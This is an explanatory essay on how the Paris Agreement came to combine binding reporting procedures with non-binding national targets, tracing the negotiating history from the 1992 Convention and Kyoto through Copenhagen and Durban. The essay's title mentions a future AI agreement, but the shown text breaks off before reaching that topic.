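# How the 2015 Paris Climate Agreement Came to Have Binding Procedures and Non-Binding Targets, and What That Suggests for an AI Agreement

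## What does it mean that the Paris Agreement is partly binding?

The Paris Agreement is a climate change treaty that governments adopted on 12 December 2015 and that entered into force on 4 November 2016. It obliges every country that joins to set its own climate target, explain the target publicly and report on progress towards it, but it does not oblige any country to reach the target.

A member of the Paris Agreement that never submits a target breaches international law, as the International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations, held in an advisory opinion of July 2025. If another member promises to cut its emissions by 40 per cent, and passes laws and spends money to do so, but cuts them by only 30 per cent, missing the target is not in itself a breach. The treaty requires members to make their best efforts, but it does not require them to succeed. "The split"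 below refers to this division between binding procedures and non-binding targets.

The Paris Agreement was made under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 (the UNFCCC, or the Convention), which aims to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that avoids dangerous interference with the climate. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, an earlier treaty under the Convention, set emission limits for 37 developed and formerly communist states and the European Union, and a state that exceeded its limit could be in breach. A Kyoto-style target is a limit that is written into a treaty and that a country is legally required to meet. The Convention also rests on the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Negotiators use "differentiation" to mean setting different duties for developed and developing countries under this principle.

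A state that has joined a treaty is a "party" to it. The parties to the Convention meet every year as the Conference of the Parties, or COP, and the Paris meeting was called COP21 because it was the twenty-first. The COP also serves as the governing meeting of the Paris Agreement, but only states that have joined the Agreement make decisions under it.

A nationally determined contribution, or NDC, is the target or plan that a country sets for itself under the Agreement, without negotiating it with other governments. In the decision adopting the treaty, printed in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-first session* (2016), the COP invited each country to submit its first NDC by the time it joined, and requested a new or updated one by 2020 and every five years after that. The information submitted with an NDC may include the target's base year and period, the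 sectors and gases it covers, and the country's explanation of why its contribution is fair and ambitious.

### Legal form and legal character

Much of the confusion about the Paris Agreement comes from treating separate questions as one, according to the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (2016). Legal form concerns whether the agreement as a whole is a treaty, while legal character concerns whether a particular provision in it creates a legal duty.

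The Paris Agreement is legally a treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies the rules on treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. Calling the Paris text an "Agreement" rather than a "Protocol" therefore does not affect its legal status. Its closing articles show that governments intended to make a treaty, because they contain clauses that a political declaration would not need. These clauses set out how states ratify and withdraw, and when the treaty takes effect (thirty days after at least 55 parties, accounting for at least 55 per cent of global emissions, have joined).

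States must carry out their treaties in good faith, but some treaty provisions require no action. In Article 7.2 of the Paris Agreement, for example, the parties recognise that adaptation, meaning adjustment to the effects of a warmer climate, is a global challenge, a statement no government could violate. Lavanya Rajamani, who served on the UN climate secretariat's drafting and advisory team in Paris, calls such provisions "non-obligations" in *The 2015 Paris Agreement* (2016) and places them at the far end of a scale that runs from hard obligations through soft ones. Rajamani adds that they are unusual in the working articles of a treaty. The Convention and Kyoto confine them to the preamble. Countries wanted them in the Paris Agreement for reassurance, such as the acknowledgement that poorer states need to adapt more when richer states cut emissions too little.

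The word "treaty" adds to the confusion because US law uses it more narrowly than international law does. In US law, a treaty is an agreement that the president may ratify only with the consent of two thirds of the senators voting, as Article II of the Constitution requires. The United States joins most of its international agreements as executive agreements, which need no such vote but are equally binding under international law. In November 2015 John Kerry, then US secretary of state, said that the Paris deal would "definitely not be a treaty", and President Hollande of France replied that without a legally binding deal there would be no accord. Bodansky's primer of December 2015, also titled *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, suggests that Kerry may have had only the American sense in mind. If so, his statement did not contradict Hollande's. The limits on what a president can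 accept without the Senate's consent strongly influenced the text of the agreement.

### Verbs and subjects

The verb usually determines a provision's legal character. "Shall" creates a duty, "should" makes a recommendation, "are encouraged to" makes a weaker one, and "may" gives permission. "Will", "aim" and "recognize" ordinarily record what the parties expect, hope or believe. Article 4, on cutting emissions (mitigation), has nineteen paragraphs. In *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations* (2026), Rajamani counts eleven that use "shall", three "should", two "may" and one "can". One of the three with "should" is Article 4.4, on economy-wide targets for developed countries, where "should" replaced "shall" on the last day of the conference.

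Whether "shall" creates a legal duty depends on the document it appears in. The 2009 Copenhagen Accord used the word without creating any legal duty, because the Accord was a political agreement and not a treaty. COP decisions mostly use "invite", "request" or "urge", and are mostly not binding. One exception is the provision in the COP21 decision that parties "shall" submit their NDCs at least 9 to 12 months before the relevant meeting. Bodansky counts this as binding once the treaty is in force, because Article 4.9 of the treaty requires parties to communicate their NDCs in accordance with that decision.

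Lawyers disagree about whether "will" creates a duty in Article 4.3, under which each new NDC "will" go beyond the last one and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition". In 2016 Rajamani classed this as a strong expectation short of a duty, and pointed out that negotiators had considered "shall" and rejected it. The International Court of Justice disagreed in 2025, holding that "will" is prescriptive here and that NDCs must become more demanding over time. Rajamani has since criticised that reasoning, despite having acted as counsel for Vanuatu in the case. The criticism is persuasive on the wording, because the drafters used "shall" in eleven neighbouring paragraphs, and "will" is plainly a prediction in the two other paragraphs of Article 4 where it occurs. One of them notes that emissions "will" take longer to peak in developing countries. The court's advisory opinion does not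 itself bind states, but, as Just Security noted when it came out, it has major persuasive force in later litigation and negotiation.

The subject of the sentence also matters. "Each Party shall" puts a duty on every country separately, so anyone can identify a country that fails to meet it. "Parties shall" may describe a joint duty, in which case no single country is clearly at fault if it goes unmet. Some provisions don't specify who must act, such as Article 4.5, under which support "shall be provided" to developing countries. The drafters used the plural inconsistently. Article 4.13 uses "Parties" for the duty to account for NDCs, but Bodansky reads it, in context, as a duty on each country, because it is hard to see how countries could account for their separate targets jointly.

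### Conduct and result

Suppose a tutor agrees to come every Tuesday and to teach a pupil as well as possible. Coming on Tuesday is an obligation of result, so a tutor who misses a Tuesday breaks it, whatever their intentions. Teaching as well as possible is an obligation of conduct. A lazy tutor breaks it, but a diligent one does not, even if the pupil fails the exam.

Article 4.2, the core of the Agreement, contains both an obligation of result and an obligation of conduct. Its first sentence requires each party to "prepare, communicate and maintain" successive NDCs that it intends to achieve. The International Court of Justice treats this as a procedural obligation of result, so a country that tries to produce an NDC and fails is still in breach. (Rajamani had classified it as an obligation of conduct in 2016.) The second sentence adds an obligation of conduct, which is that countries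 must "pursue domestic mitigation measures" directed at the goals in their NDCs. Kyoto, by contrast, imposed obligations of result on emissions themselves, so countries had to meet their limits.

In 2016 Bodansky read the second sentence as demanding only modest effort. Its verb is only "pursue", its object is only an "aim", and its subject is "Parties", so the duty is arguably collective, and in any case it does not require each country to implement or achieve its NDC. The court agreed that no country has to guarantee the outcome, but it read the duty as falling on each country individually and as requiring measures reasonably capable of achieving the target, such as legislation, administrative procedures and a means of enforcing them. The second country in the opening example complied because it passed laws and spent money. If it had published its 40 per cent target and then done nothing,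 it would have broken Article 4.2 on the court's reading.

The court also narrowed countries' freedom over what they promise. It held that an NDC must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the treaty's temperature goal, which it took to be 1.5°C, and that submitting an empty document does not satisfy Article 4. Rajamani thinks it is a stretch to derive requirements about content from a procedural duty to submit, but finds the court's wider case for such requirements robust. In 2015 it was accurate to say that Paris leaves the content of targets to each country. The court's ruling means that statement now needs qualifying, although no rule prescribes a number for any country.

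In the official text, the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, the provisions that make up the split combine verb and subject as follows.

| Article | Matter | Subject | Verb | Legal character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2, first sentence | Prepare, communicate and maintain NDCs | Each Party | shall | Binding, obligation of result |
| 4.2, second sentence | Pursue domestic measures aimed at the NDC's objectives | Parties | shall | Binding, obligation of conduct; no duty to achieve the NDC |
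| 4.3 | Each new NDC goes further than the last | Each Party's NDC | will | Strong expectation; prescriptive according to the court |
| 4.4, developed countries | Economy-wide absolute targets | Developed country Parties | should | Recommendation |
| 4.4, developing countries | Greater efforts; economy-wide targets over time | Developing country Parties | should; are encouraged to | Recommendation; encouragement |
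| 4.8 | Information that makes the NDC clear | All Parties | shall | Binding |
| 4.9 | A new NDC every five years | Each Party | shall | Binding, obligation of result |
| 4.13 | Accounting for the NDC | Parties | shall | Binding, on each country despite the plural |
| 13.7 | Emissions inventory and data on progress | Each Party | shall | Binding |

### Binding, enforceable, precise, usable in court

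Some eminent commentators concluded that this arrangement was hardly law. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former president of the American Society of International Law, wrote in December 2015 that treaties need enforceable rules backed by sanctions and that Paris was essentially "a statement of good intentions". Richard Falk, another international lawyer, called it voluntary. Bodansky replies that both applied the wrong test, and he separates bindingness from three things that people tend to treat as part of it.

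Whether a rule is legally binding is separate from whether it is enforced, how precise it is, and whether a court can apply it. Enforcement usually means sanctions, and a rule can be binding without them. Sanctions can also apply where no legal rule has been broken. The Pelly Amendment, a US statute, provides for trade sanctions against countries that undermine an international conservation programme, whether or not they have acted illegally. The Paris Agreement's duty to "pursue domestic mitigation measures" is binding but vague, while an NDC that promises a 40 per cent cut by a given year is precise, even though the country has no legal duty to achieve it. Courts can generally apply only legal rules, but many legal rules fall outside any court's jurisdiction. These properties tend to occur together in domestic law, so people used to that system are suspicious when they are missing. Many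 international agreements, perhaps most, make no provision for courts and very little for enforcement.

Bodansky concedes that it is hard to explain what "binding" means without going in a circle. Bindingness comes down to a state of mind, which the philosopher H.L.A. Hart called the internal point of view. The officials who apply a binding rule regard compliance as required, whereas they would regard following a recommendation as optional. Governments may therefore take a legal commitment more seriously than a political one and judge other governments more harshly for breaking it, so a government that breaks one does more damage to its reputation. Bodansky reports that empirical studies have not settled whether this changes behaviour much.

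Article 15 of the Agreement creates a compliance committee of experts that must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way, so it cannot impose penalties. The committee may open a case on its own initiative only over certain binding procedural duties, including the duty to submit an NDC. Rajamani records that by April 2025 it had opened cases on 171 parties over that duty alone. Its rules forbid it to examine an NDC's contents.

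## Why did negotiators give up binding emission targets like Kyoto's?

The first international emission target was not binding. Under Article 4.2 of the 1992 Convention, developed countries and the formerly communist countries of Europe were to limit their emissions with the aim of returning them to 1990 levels by 2000. Bodansky thinks the legal character of this target was perhaps the hardest question in the negotiation. Governments settled it by making the target an aim instead of a duty. Only these countries, called Annex I countries after the list that names them, had a target. In the preamble (UNFCCC, *Full Text of the Convention*), governments noted that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, and that emissions per person in developing countries were still low.

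### From an aim to a duty

The COP first met in Berlin in the spring of 1995. Delegates concluded that the aim was inadequate and that they needed a new agreement for the years after 2000, but they disagreed about who should take on new duties. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, a German paper circulated before the conference had proposed different commitments for different groups of developing countries. Other rich countries liked the idea that the more industrialised developing countries should accept some responsibility for their emissions, but developing countries consistently rejected it. India, which had opposed negotiating a new protocol, changed its position in Berlin and gathered 72 countries behind a draft decision. Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister and president of the conference, spent the last night going between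 delegations to find a compromise.

The compromise became known as the Berlin Mandate. Wayne Morrissey reprinted it in *Global Climate Change* (1996), a briefing for the US Congress. Governments agreed to negotiate "quantified limitation and reduction objectives" for Annex I countries, with dates such as 2005, 2010 and 2020, and not to introduce any new commitments for other countries. They did not decide whether the objectives would be legally binding.

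By the next COP, in Geneva in July 1996, the non-binding aim was clearly failing. Merkel told delegates that fifteen developed countries, accounting for 55 per cent of the parties' emissions, expected to emit more in 2000 than in 1990. Most Annex I countries were not keeping their voluntary commitments, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 8–19 July 1996* (1996).

The United States then came out in favour of binding targets for the first time, though it later became the most important country to refuse them. Morrissey reports that State Department officials wanted to get away from empty pledges and argued that binding targets would force governments to work out realistically what they needed to do. In the UNFCCC's *Ministerial Declaration* (1996), issued in Geneva, ministers largely followed the American position and instructed their negotiators to produce "quantified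 legally-binding objectives" for Annex I countries. Sixteen delegations, many of them from oil-producing states, objected, so the conference took note of the declaration without adopting it. Australia and New Zealand complained that nobody had adequately defined "legally binding".

American support came with conditions. The United States wanted targets for some time between 2010 and 2020, not for 2005 as the small island states and the European Union had proposed. It wanted each country to be free to choose its own policies and to trade emission allowances. Its officials also stressed that any medium-term or long-term goal would need all countries, developed and developing, to participate. A year earlier in Berlin, governments had ruled out new commitments for developing countries.

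### The Senate's two conditions and Kyoto's targets

In 1992, the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee said it expected any later agreement on emission targets to come before the Senate. On 25 July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the full Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution setting out what it would not accept. The resolution is known as Byrd-Hagel after its lead sponsors, Robert Byrd, a Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican.

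In the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), senators declared that the United States should not sign a climate agreement, at Kyoto or later, if it failed either of two conditions:

- If the agreement required Annex I countries to limit or reduce emissions, it also had to set specific, scheduled commitments for developing countries within the same compliance period.
- The agreement could not seriously harm the US economy.

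The State Department had proposed to discuss limits for developing countries only after governments had adopted a protocol in Kyoto. The Senate rejected that sequence. Senators expected developing countries to emit more than developed countries as early as 2015, and they feared that American jobs and industry would suffer if only developed countries had limits.

The resolution expressed the Senate's opinion and did not bind the president. But 34 senators can block an Article II treaty, and more than sixty had sponsored this resolution. The first condition was also incompatible with the Berlin Mandate, so if negotiators in Kyoto followed their mandate, they would produce a treaty that the Senate had already said it opposed.

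In Kyoto in December 1997, governments agreed targets for the countries listed in Annex B of the Protocol, each set as a percentage of the country's emissions in a base year, usually 1990. Canada's target was 6 per cent below 1990 (Toronto Star, *Hitting Bottom*, 2011), and the United States' target was 7 per cent below. Each target applied to average emissions over the five years from 2008 to 2012, so Canada could emit five times 94 per cent of its 1990 total across the period. A country that emitted more could buy allowances or credits from abroad to cover the difference. The Protocol also had a compliance system that could impose sanctions, as Jacob Werksman, a lead negotiator for the European Union in the Paris talks, notes in *Remarks on the International Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (2020).

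The Senate never voted on the Protocol. In 2001 President George W. Bush announced that he would not ratify it, as the law professor David Wirth recounts in *Cracking the American Climate Negotiators' Hidden Code* (2016). Kyoto took effect without the United States on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption. By then, according to Bodansky, the countries with targets produced only about a quarter of global emissions. Many developing countries had ratified the Protocol, but it set no targets for them.

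Todd Stern joined the US negotiating team in 1997 and led it from 2009 to 2016. He told Jean Chemnick, in *Todd Stern on Paris, the future and learning from the past* (2016), that Kyoto had drawn a "sharp, bright line" between a few rich countries with binding commitments and everyone else. When he took over, he considered another such agreement "a complete and total nonstarter" for the United States.

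### Copenhagen and Cancun

Kyoto's targets ran only to 2012, so governments had to decide what would follow them. They opened negotiations in Bali in 2007 without specifying whether the result would be a treaty, but many people hoped and assumed that the Copenhagen conference of December 2009 would adopt one. American opponents of a new treaty still relied on the Senate's 1997 vote. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, for example, published an article titled *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen*.

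The conference produced no treaty, but a group of leaders negotiated a political agreement called the Copenhagen Accord. In Kyoto, governments had bargained over each other's targets and written the results into a treaty. Under the Accord, each country chose its own target and had no legal duty to meet it. Developing countries could submit pledges too. The United States offered to cut emissions by about 17 per cent from 2005 levels by 2020. China offered to cut the carbon dioxide it emitted per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 per cent over the same period, which allowed its total emissions to keep rising if its economy grew fast enough.

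Many who had wanted a treaty were bitterly disappointed. A year later, the COP brought the same system into the UN process through decisions called the Cancun Agreements. These were not legally binding either, yet Bodansky recalls that they were widely celebrated, because by then people expected less. By the end of 2010, more than 80 countries, together producing around 80 per cent of global emissions, had made pledges.

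This coverage was more than three times Kyoto's, but it counted the emissions of every country that had made a promise, including those whose promises allowed their emissions to grow. Kyoto's figure of a quarter counted only emissions under binding absolute limits.

Negotiators gave up binding targets gradually. Werksman describes the years from 2012 to 2020 as an experiment with two tracks, in which some developed countries took on a second round of Kyoto targets while the rest of the world made voluntary pledges. But the Kyoto track was shrinking. Dawn's *Canada withdraws from Kyoto Protocol* (2011) reports that Canada, Japan and Russia said in 2010 they would not accept new targets under the Protocol.

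### Canada's exit

Canada went further and left Kyoto. It had ratified the Protocol in 2002, but since 2006 its government had said it would not implement the agreement. Peter Kent, the environment minister, announced the withdrawal on 12 December 2011. He said Canada was so far behind its target that staying in would mean spending about $14 billion on foreign carbon credits, according to a Globe and Mail report excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists (2011). He blamed the previous Liberal government for accepting a target without a plan to meet it. He also argued that the Protocol "cannot work" because it did not cover the two largest emitters, the United States and China, as DW reported in *Quitting Kyoto* (2011).

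Any party could legally leave Kyoto on one year's notice once it had been a member for three years. According to the UNFCCC secretariat's *Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol and its effects on Canada's reporting* (2014), Canada gave formal notice on 15 December 2011 and ceased to be a party on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the five-year target period ended. The final emissions inventory for that period was not due until April 2014. Canada had therefore left before anyone could formally establish that it had missed its target, so the country that most obviously deserved Kyoto's sanctions avoided them.

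Canada would not accept a binding limit on its emissions, but it kept reporting them on time. It remained a member of the Convention, which requires developed countries to submit an emissions inventory every year. It submitted one on the deadline of 15 April 2013 and another four days early in 2014, leaving out only the extra information that Kyoto required. This is weak evidence that binding procedures work, because reporting costs far less than $14 billion, but it does suggest why negotiators later found them easier to agree on.

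Canada's exit came after Copenhagen and Cancun, so it cannot explain the change made there. But it gave opponents of binding targets a vivid example for the Paris negotiations. Governments meeting in Durban had agreed to those negotiations the day before Kent's announcement.

### Was the legal form to blame?

Negotiators drew opposite lessons from these events. Some argued that Kyoto's binding targets had frightened countries away, and that the Protocol provided no remedy when members failed to comply or withdrew. Werksman reports that supporters of binding agreements instead blamed Kyoto's failure on the unwillingness of the United States and other major economies to act on climate change, not on its legal form. Each position suited those who held it, since the European Union had accepted Kyoto's limits and wanted its competitors to face the same standard, while the United States wanted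 an agreement it could join.

The argument against binding targets is that because governments take legal commitments more seriously, they may refuse to make them or may promise less to be safe. Bodansky suggests that far fewer countries would have made pledges in Copenhagen if the pledges had been binding. This is plausible, particularly for large developing countries, which had refused binding limits since Berlin. But it is a judgement about something that did not happen, and the sharp rise in coverage after Kyoto does not prove it, because governments changed several things at once.

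| Agreement | Who had targets | Who set the numbers | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention, 1992 | Annex I countries | Governments jointly, one aim for all | No |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Annex I countries that joined | Governments jointly, country by country | Yes |
| Copenhagen and Cancun, 2009–2010 | Any country that made a pledge | Each country for itself | No |

Between Kyoto and Copenhagen, targets stopped being binding, but countries also began to choose their own targets, and developing countries began to take part. Any of these changes could have brought more countries in. Nobody had tried making self-chosen targets binding, though a country might well accept a legal duty to meet a modest target it chose itself and still reject one that other governments had pressed on it.

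The history of the Convention's non-binding target, which came before Kyoto, supports Werksman's side. Most of the countries concerned were missing that target within four years, so the binding form was probably not Kyoto's main problem. That early failure was one reason governments turned to binding targets. Canada would probably have missed a non-binding target too, since its government did not intend to carry out the policies needed to meet one.

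The Senate's resolution is also weaker evidence against binding targets than it first appears, because senators did not ask for voluntary commitments. Their first condition called for extending commitments to developing countries, and their second concerned the cost. They objected most clearly to an agreement that bound the United States but not China and India.

Unwillingness was only part of the reason. The US Senate insisted on similar treatment for developing countries, and those countries refused binding limits. An agreement could therefore bind only rich countries, in which case the United States would stay out, or treat countries more alike, in which case the targets could not be binding. The legal form mattered because of these two demands together, though neither was an objection to binding targets in general. Those who wanted to give up binding targets therefore had the better case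 on participation, at least for an agreement that had to include the United States, China and India.

Negotiators had much less evidence that binding targets lower ambition. The American position of 1996 fits the idea, because the United States asked for later dates when it accepted binding targets. But its officials also said that they did not yet know enough to set a target for 2005 and that rapid cuts would hurt the economy. Those would have been reasons to delay a voluntary target too. The pledges made after Copenhagen did not settle the question either, since no one knows what the same governments would have offered under a binding agreement.

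Stern told Chemnick that his main policy lesson from Kyoto was to have every country put forward a target that was not binding under international law. The European Union still wanted a treaty with binding targets.

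## How did a binding treaty with non-binding targets become the plan before Paris?

The negotiations that led to Paris began with a bargain at the Durban conference in December 2011. Kyoto's first targets were due to expire at the end of 2012, and the European Union offered to take on a second round if every country, including the United States, China and India, would negotiate a new, legally binding agreement. Connie Hedegaard, the EU's climate commissioner, said this was not too much to ask, since the EU would be almost alone in the second Kyoto round.

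Under a mandate known as the Durban Platform, governments agreed to develop "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force". They planned to finish it by 2015 and have it take effect from 2020.

### Durban's three options

A protocol, such as Kyoto, is a treaty made under a parent treaty. "Another legal instrument" also meant a treaty, such as an amendment to the Convention. But nobody could say for certain what "an agreed outcome with legal force" meant.

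Most countries wanted a treaty, including the EU, the small island states and the least developed countries. India, largely to protect its room to develop, insisted on keeping open the option of a COP decision instead, and China supported India.

The draft that reached the final session offered "a legal outcome" as the third option. Raman's *Major clash of paradigms in launch of new climate talks*, written for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, reports that Hedegaard asked for the option's removal. She said the phrase cast doubt on whether countries were ready to commit themselves. Jayanthi Natarajan, India's environment minister, asked how she could sign a "blank cheque" for an agreement whose contents she did not know. *Time-out*, in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, records that Grenada, speaking for the small island states, answered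 that the extra option was a way of "climbing down the ladder".

At about 3.30 in the morning the South African president of the conference, Maite Nkoana-Mashabane, suspended the session so that the EU and India could talk in what she called a "huddle". Other delegations soon joined them. One witness told Raman that India offered to give up "legal outcome" if the text mentioned equity and common but differentiated responsibilities. The EU was willing, but Todd Stern, the chief US negotiator, said those words would "never fly" for the United States. Brazil's chief negotiator then suggested "agreed outcome with legal force", and everyone accepted it. If the witness was right, the third option survived because of a dispute about differentiation. But the account comes from one unnamed person, and the Third World Network sympathised with India's position. The conference closed about a day and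 a half late, at 6.22 a.m. on Sunday 11 December according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Durban Climate Change Conference* (2011).

Raman reports that many delegates wondered how the new phrase differed from the old one. Bodansky explains that its vagueness made it acceptable. The EU could point to "legal force" as a promise that the result would be legal in character. India could still argue that a COP decision would be enough if it recorded actions that had legal force under each country's own law. For example, if India passed an energy efficiency law and a COP decision listed it, the law would bind Indian companies, but India would have no legal obligation to other countries.

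Accounts differ about what the United States wanted. Bodansky counts it among the countries that pushed for a treaty, while Werksman says it was looking for something indeterminate between a treaty and a COP decision. Down To Earth reported that American delegates clearly preferred a non-binding deal but did little to stop the EU. These accounts are consistent if the United States would already accept a treaty as long as its targets were not binding, which was its later position.

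Susan Biniaz, the State Department's lead climate lawyer, gave an American reading of the mandate in a September 2015 talk, published in *Climate Change Negotiations* (Biniaz 2016). She said the outcome needed more legal content than the Copenhagen Accord but did not have to be "a fully legally binding instrument". She also stressed that the mandate called for an agreement "applicable to all Parties". Unlike the Berlin Mandate, the Durban Platform contained no exemption for developing countries.

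### From "commitments" to "contributions"

The Durban Platform required all countries to take part but did not settle how to set their targets. Biniaz describes one theoretical method, which was to calculate how much the world could emit without exceeding 2°C of warming and then give each country a share. She thought many countries would refuse to let others set their emissions limits, and that governments would never agree on a formula.

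Adrian Macey, New Zealand's first climate ambassador, notes in *The Atmosphere the Paris Agreement and global governance* (2017) that sharing emissions equally per person would suit India but not China, although both were developing countries with very large populations. Every country could also plead special circumstances. New Zealand, for example, already got much of its electricity from renewable sources, and a large share of its emissions came from farming.

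The American negotiators proposed that each country "nationally determine" its own target. Because countries might choose easy ones, the Americans also proposed that countries publish their targets well before the Paris conference. They hoped public scrutiny would push governments to set the most ambitious targets they could.

Governments adopted this approach at the Warsaw conference of November 2013, where they invited every country to prepare a target and communicate it before the Paris conference. Many delegates thought the word "commitments" implied a legal duty, so governments called the targets "contributions" instead, a word that Werksman says appealed to them because it was "devoid of meaning". This produced the term "nationally determined contribution" (NDC). Countries called the versions they submitted before Paris "intended" contributions, or INDCs, and most countries' INDCs became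 their NDCs when they joined the Agreement.

Officially, the new word "contributions" did not prejudge whether the targets would be binding. Werksman thinks that in practice it very likely made binding targets less likely and a binding treaty more likely. The countries that were wary of a treaty mainly feared a legal limit on their emissions, so a treaty was less of a threat to them if its targets were only "contributions".

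This is a plausible reading by someone who was in the negotiations, but the word did not settle the matter. In March 2014 Nauru, speaking for the small island states, called for a protocol with "fair and legally binding contributions", according to the Third World Network. Argentina objected to reading "nationally determined" as a licence for countries to do as they liked, and said developed countries still had to take the lead.

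### New Zealand's schedules

New Zealand began looking for a way to combine flexibility with common rules soon after Durban. In a July 2012 submission, it called for all countries to participate "on an equal legal footing", under an agreement flexible enough to suit their different circumstances (New Zealand, 2012). By 2014 it had worked out how an agreement might combine the two.

Under its March 2014 proposal, each country would put its target in a national "schedule" outside the legally binding agreement. According to a summary by IISD (2014), the research institute that publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the binding agreement would still require all countries to report under one system and to make their targets more ambitious over time.

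Stern endorsed the idea at Yale University on 14 October 2014, in a speech titled *Seizing the Opportunity for Progress on Climate* (2014). The NZ Herald reported that he called it "the most interesting proposal on the table". He described a legal duty for countries to submit a schedule, with binding rules on accounting, reporting, review and regular updating, but the content of the schedule would not be internationally binding. This is very close to the split that governments adopted in Paris fourteen months later. Company law often makes a similar distinction, requiring a company to publish audited accounts but not to make the profit it forecast.

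New Zealand wanted the binding part to be demanding, as New Zealand's *Submission to the Ad Hoc Working Group on the Durban Platform* (2015) shows. It proposed the following rules for targets:

- Countries would have to express their targets in a form that others could quantify.
- At least part of each target could not depend on foreign money, except for the least developed countries and small island states.
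- A new target should not be weaker than the previous one, except in circumstances beyond the country's control.
- A country whose first target did not meet the requirements would have to revise it before making it final.

Each country would submit its final schedule when it ratified the agreement, and the UN climate secretariat could check it for the required information. New Zealand gave the example of an imaginary country that planned to halve its emissions from 1990 levels. That country's final schedule was a short standard form that stated the target, the base year, any gases or sectors left out, the method of counting emissions from land, and whether the country meant to use international carbon markets. New Zealand also wanted to cut countries' explanations of why their targets were fair, which it considered extraneous. The Paris conference kept a place for those explanations, and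 many countries later made all or part of their targets conditional.

Others besides New Zealand were also considering a "hybrid" agreement. Macey recalls that after Durban, negotiators spent much time discussing which elements should be binding, often in informal meetings and with help from researchers. By June 2014, the American climate policy institute C2ES (2014) was describing a hybrid as the emerging approach. It expected flexibility to encourage countries to join, and international rules on transparency and accountability to push them to do more than they otherwise would.

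At Yale, Stern argued that the hybrid would attract more countries and encourage more ambitious commitments. He said binding targets would deter some countries from joining, while others would "inevitably lowball their commitments out of anxiety", as Darby reports in *Chief negotiator Todd Stern argues for a climate deal*. He expected publicity to "goad" governments into better offers, and clear rules to let people hold leaders to account if they fell short. He knew some would object that the targets were not binding, but said "we would counsel against that kind of orthodoxy", according to the Taipei Times.

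Stern's prediction about participation was partly about his own government, because the United States was one of the countries that binding targets would keep out. That made the prediction credible, but it was also a negotiating position. His prediction about low targets was about other governments' motives, which he knew less directly.

RNZ's *Controversial NZ proposal at emissions conference* (2015) reports a similar reason from Tim Groser, New Zealand's climate minister, who said in November 2015 that the United States and China would join only if the compliance system did not threaten them. James Shaw, co-leader of New Zealand's Green Party, replied that an agreement would do nothing for the environment unless it was completely binding. He compared the plan to trade agreements that contain fine words about environmental standards but no way to enforce them. The comparison fits the targets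 better than it fits the reporting rules, which New Zealand wanted to make binding.

### The case for binding targets

Other countries' emissions threatened the survival of the small island states. Grenada told the Durban conference that a single hurricane had devastated its economy within hours. The islands had wanted larger cuts under Kyoto but did not get them in Durban, and Grenada said this was why they were trying to raise ambition through the legal form of the next agreement. Werksman, who once advised the islands, says they needed to be confident that the agreement their survival depended on was as strong as possible.

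Like the islands, the EU wanted strong targets, and it also wanted its competitors held to Kyoto's standard. Werksman gives several reasons to expect a legal commitment to change what governments do. By binding itself, a government tells others that they can rely on its promise. Parliaments are more often involved in approving a treaty than a political declaration, and they may pass laws to carry the treaty out. Campaigners can then use the commitment to press the government, sometimes in court. A later government may also find an agreement harder to abandon if more than one branch of government has ratified it.

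International institutions can build on treaties too, as the World Bank does when it considers a country's obligations under environmental treaties in assessing projects there. Bodansky adds that treaty duties can become part of officials' routine work. At informal meetings, he also noticed that some negotiators wanted legal commitments for a more political reason. The public tends to believe that binding agreements are more effective, so leaders could more easily present one as a success.

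The United States and the large emerging economies each had their own reasons to be uneasy about binding commitments, so many governments feared that the two sides would agree on something weak.

Supporters of binding targets did not all want another Kyoto. Tuvalu, speaking for the least developed countries, proposed writing countries' numerical targets into an annex to the agreement, the Third World Network reported in 2014. The targets would be legally binding, and the COP could change them only to make them more ambitious. AILAC, a group of Latin American and Caribbean countries, proposed that each country choose its own contribution and then have a legal duty to meet it, according to IISD.

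Stern's objection about low targets applied especially to this untried combination of self-chosen and binding targets. A government that chooses its own target and will be legally responsible for missing it has an obvious reason to choose one it is sure to meet.

Biniaz answered the case for binding targets more generally. She said there were many examples of countries breaking binding commitments and keeping non-binding ones, and that reporting and review could hold countries to account whether or not their targets were binding. Canada's withdrawal from Kyoto supports her first point and also counts against the hope that a ratified target will outlast a change of government, though it is only one case.

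The argument about reliance is harder to answer. Reporting lets a small island state find out that a large emitter has missed its target, but if the target is not binding, the miss alone gives the island no legal complaint. A binding target would have given it one, although the island might have had no court in which to bring it.

### How a treaty became the shared assumption

For about three years, negotiators worked without deciding which of the three Durban options they were pursuing. In Lima in December 2014, governments noted in their decision that the arrangements for INDCs were "without prejudice" to the contributions' legal nature. They also asked the UN climate secretariat to send out a negotiating text in 2015, and said this would not prejudge the choice among the Durban options.

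Governments needed the second disclaimer because the Convention requires that they receive the text of a proposed protocol at least six months before the meeting that adopts it. Missing that deadline would have prevented them from adopting a protocol in Paris, but meeting it might have seemed to concede that the result would be a protocol. The disclaimer let them keep the option of a protocol without conceding that they would adopt one, and it covered the text that negotiators completed in Geneva in February 2015.

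Because of the first disclaimer, governments had to choose their targets without knowing for certain whether the targets would be binding. The United States announced its target jointly with China in November 2014, and about a hundred countries had submitted INDCs by mid-September 2015. These targets therefore don't reliably show what countries offer when they know their promises are non-binding, because a cautious government might have chosen a number that it could accept as a legal duty.

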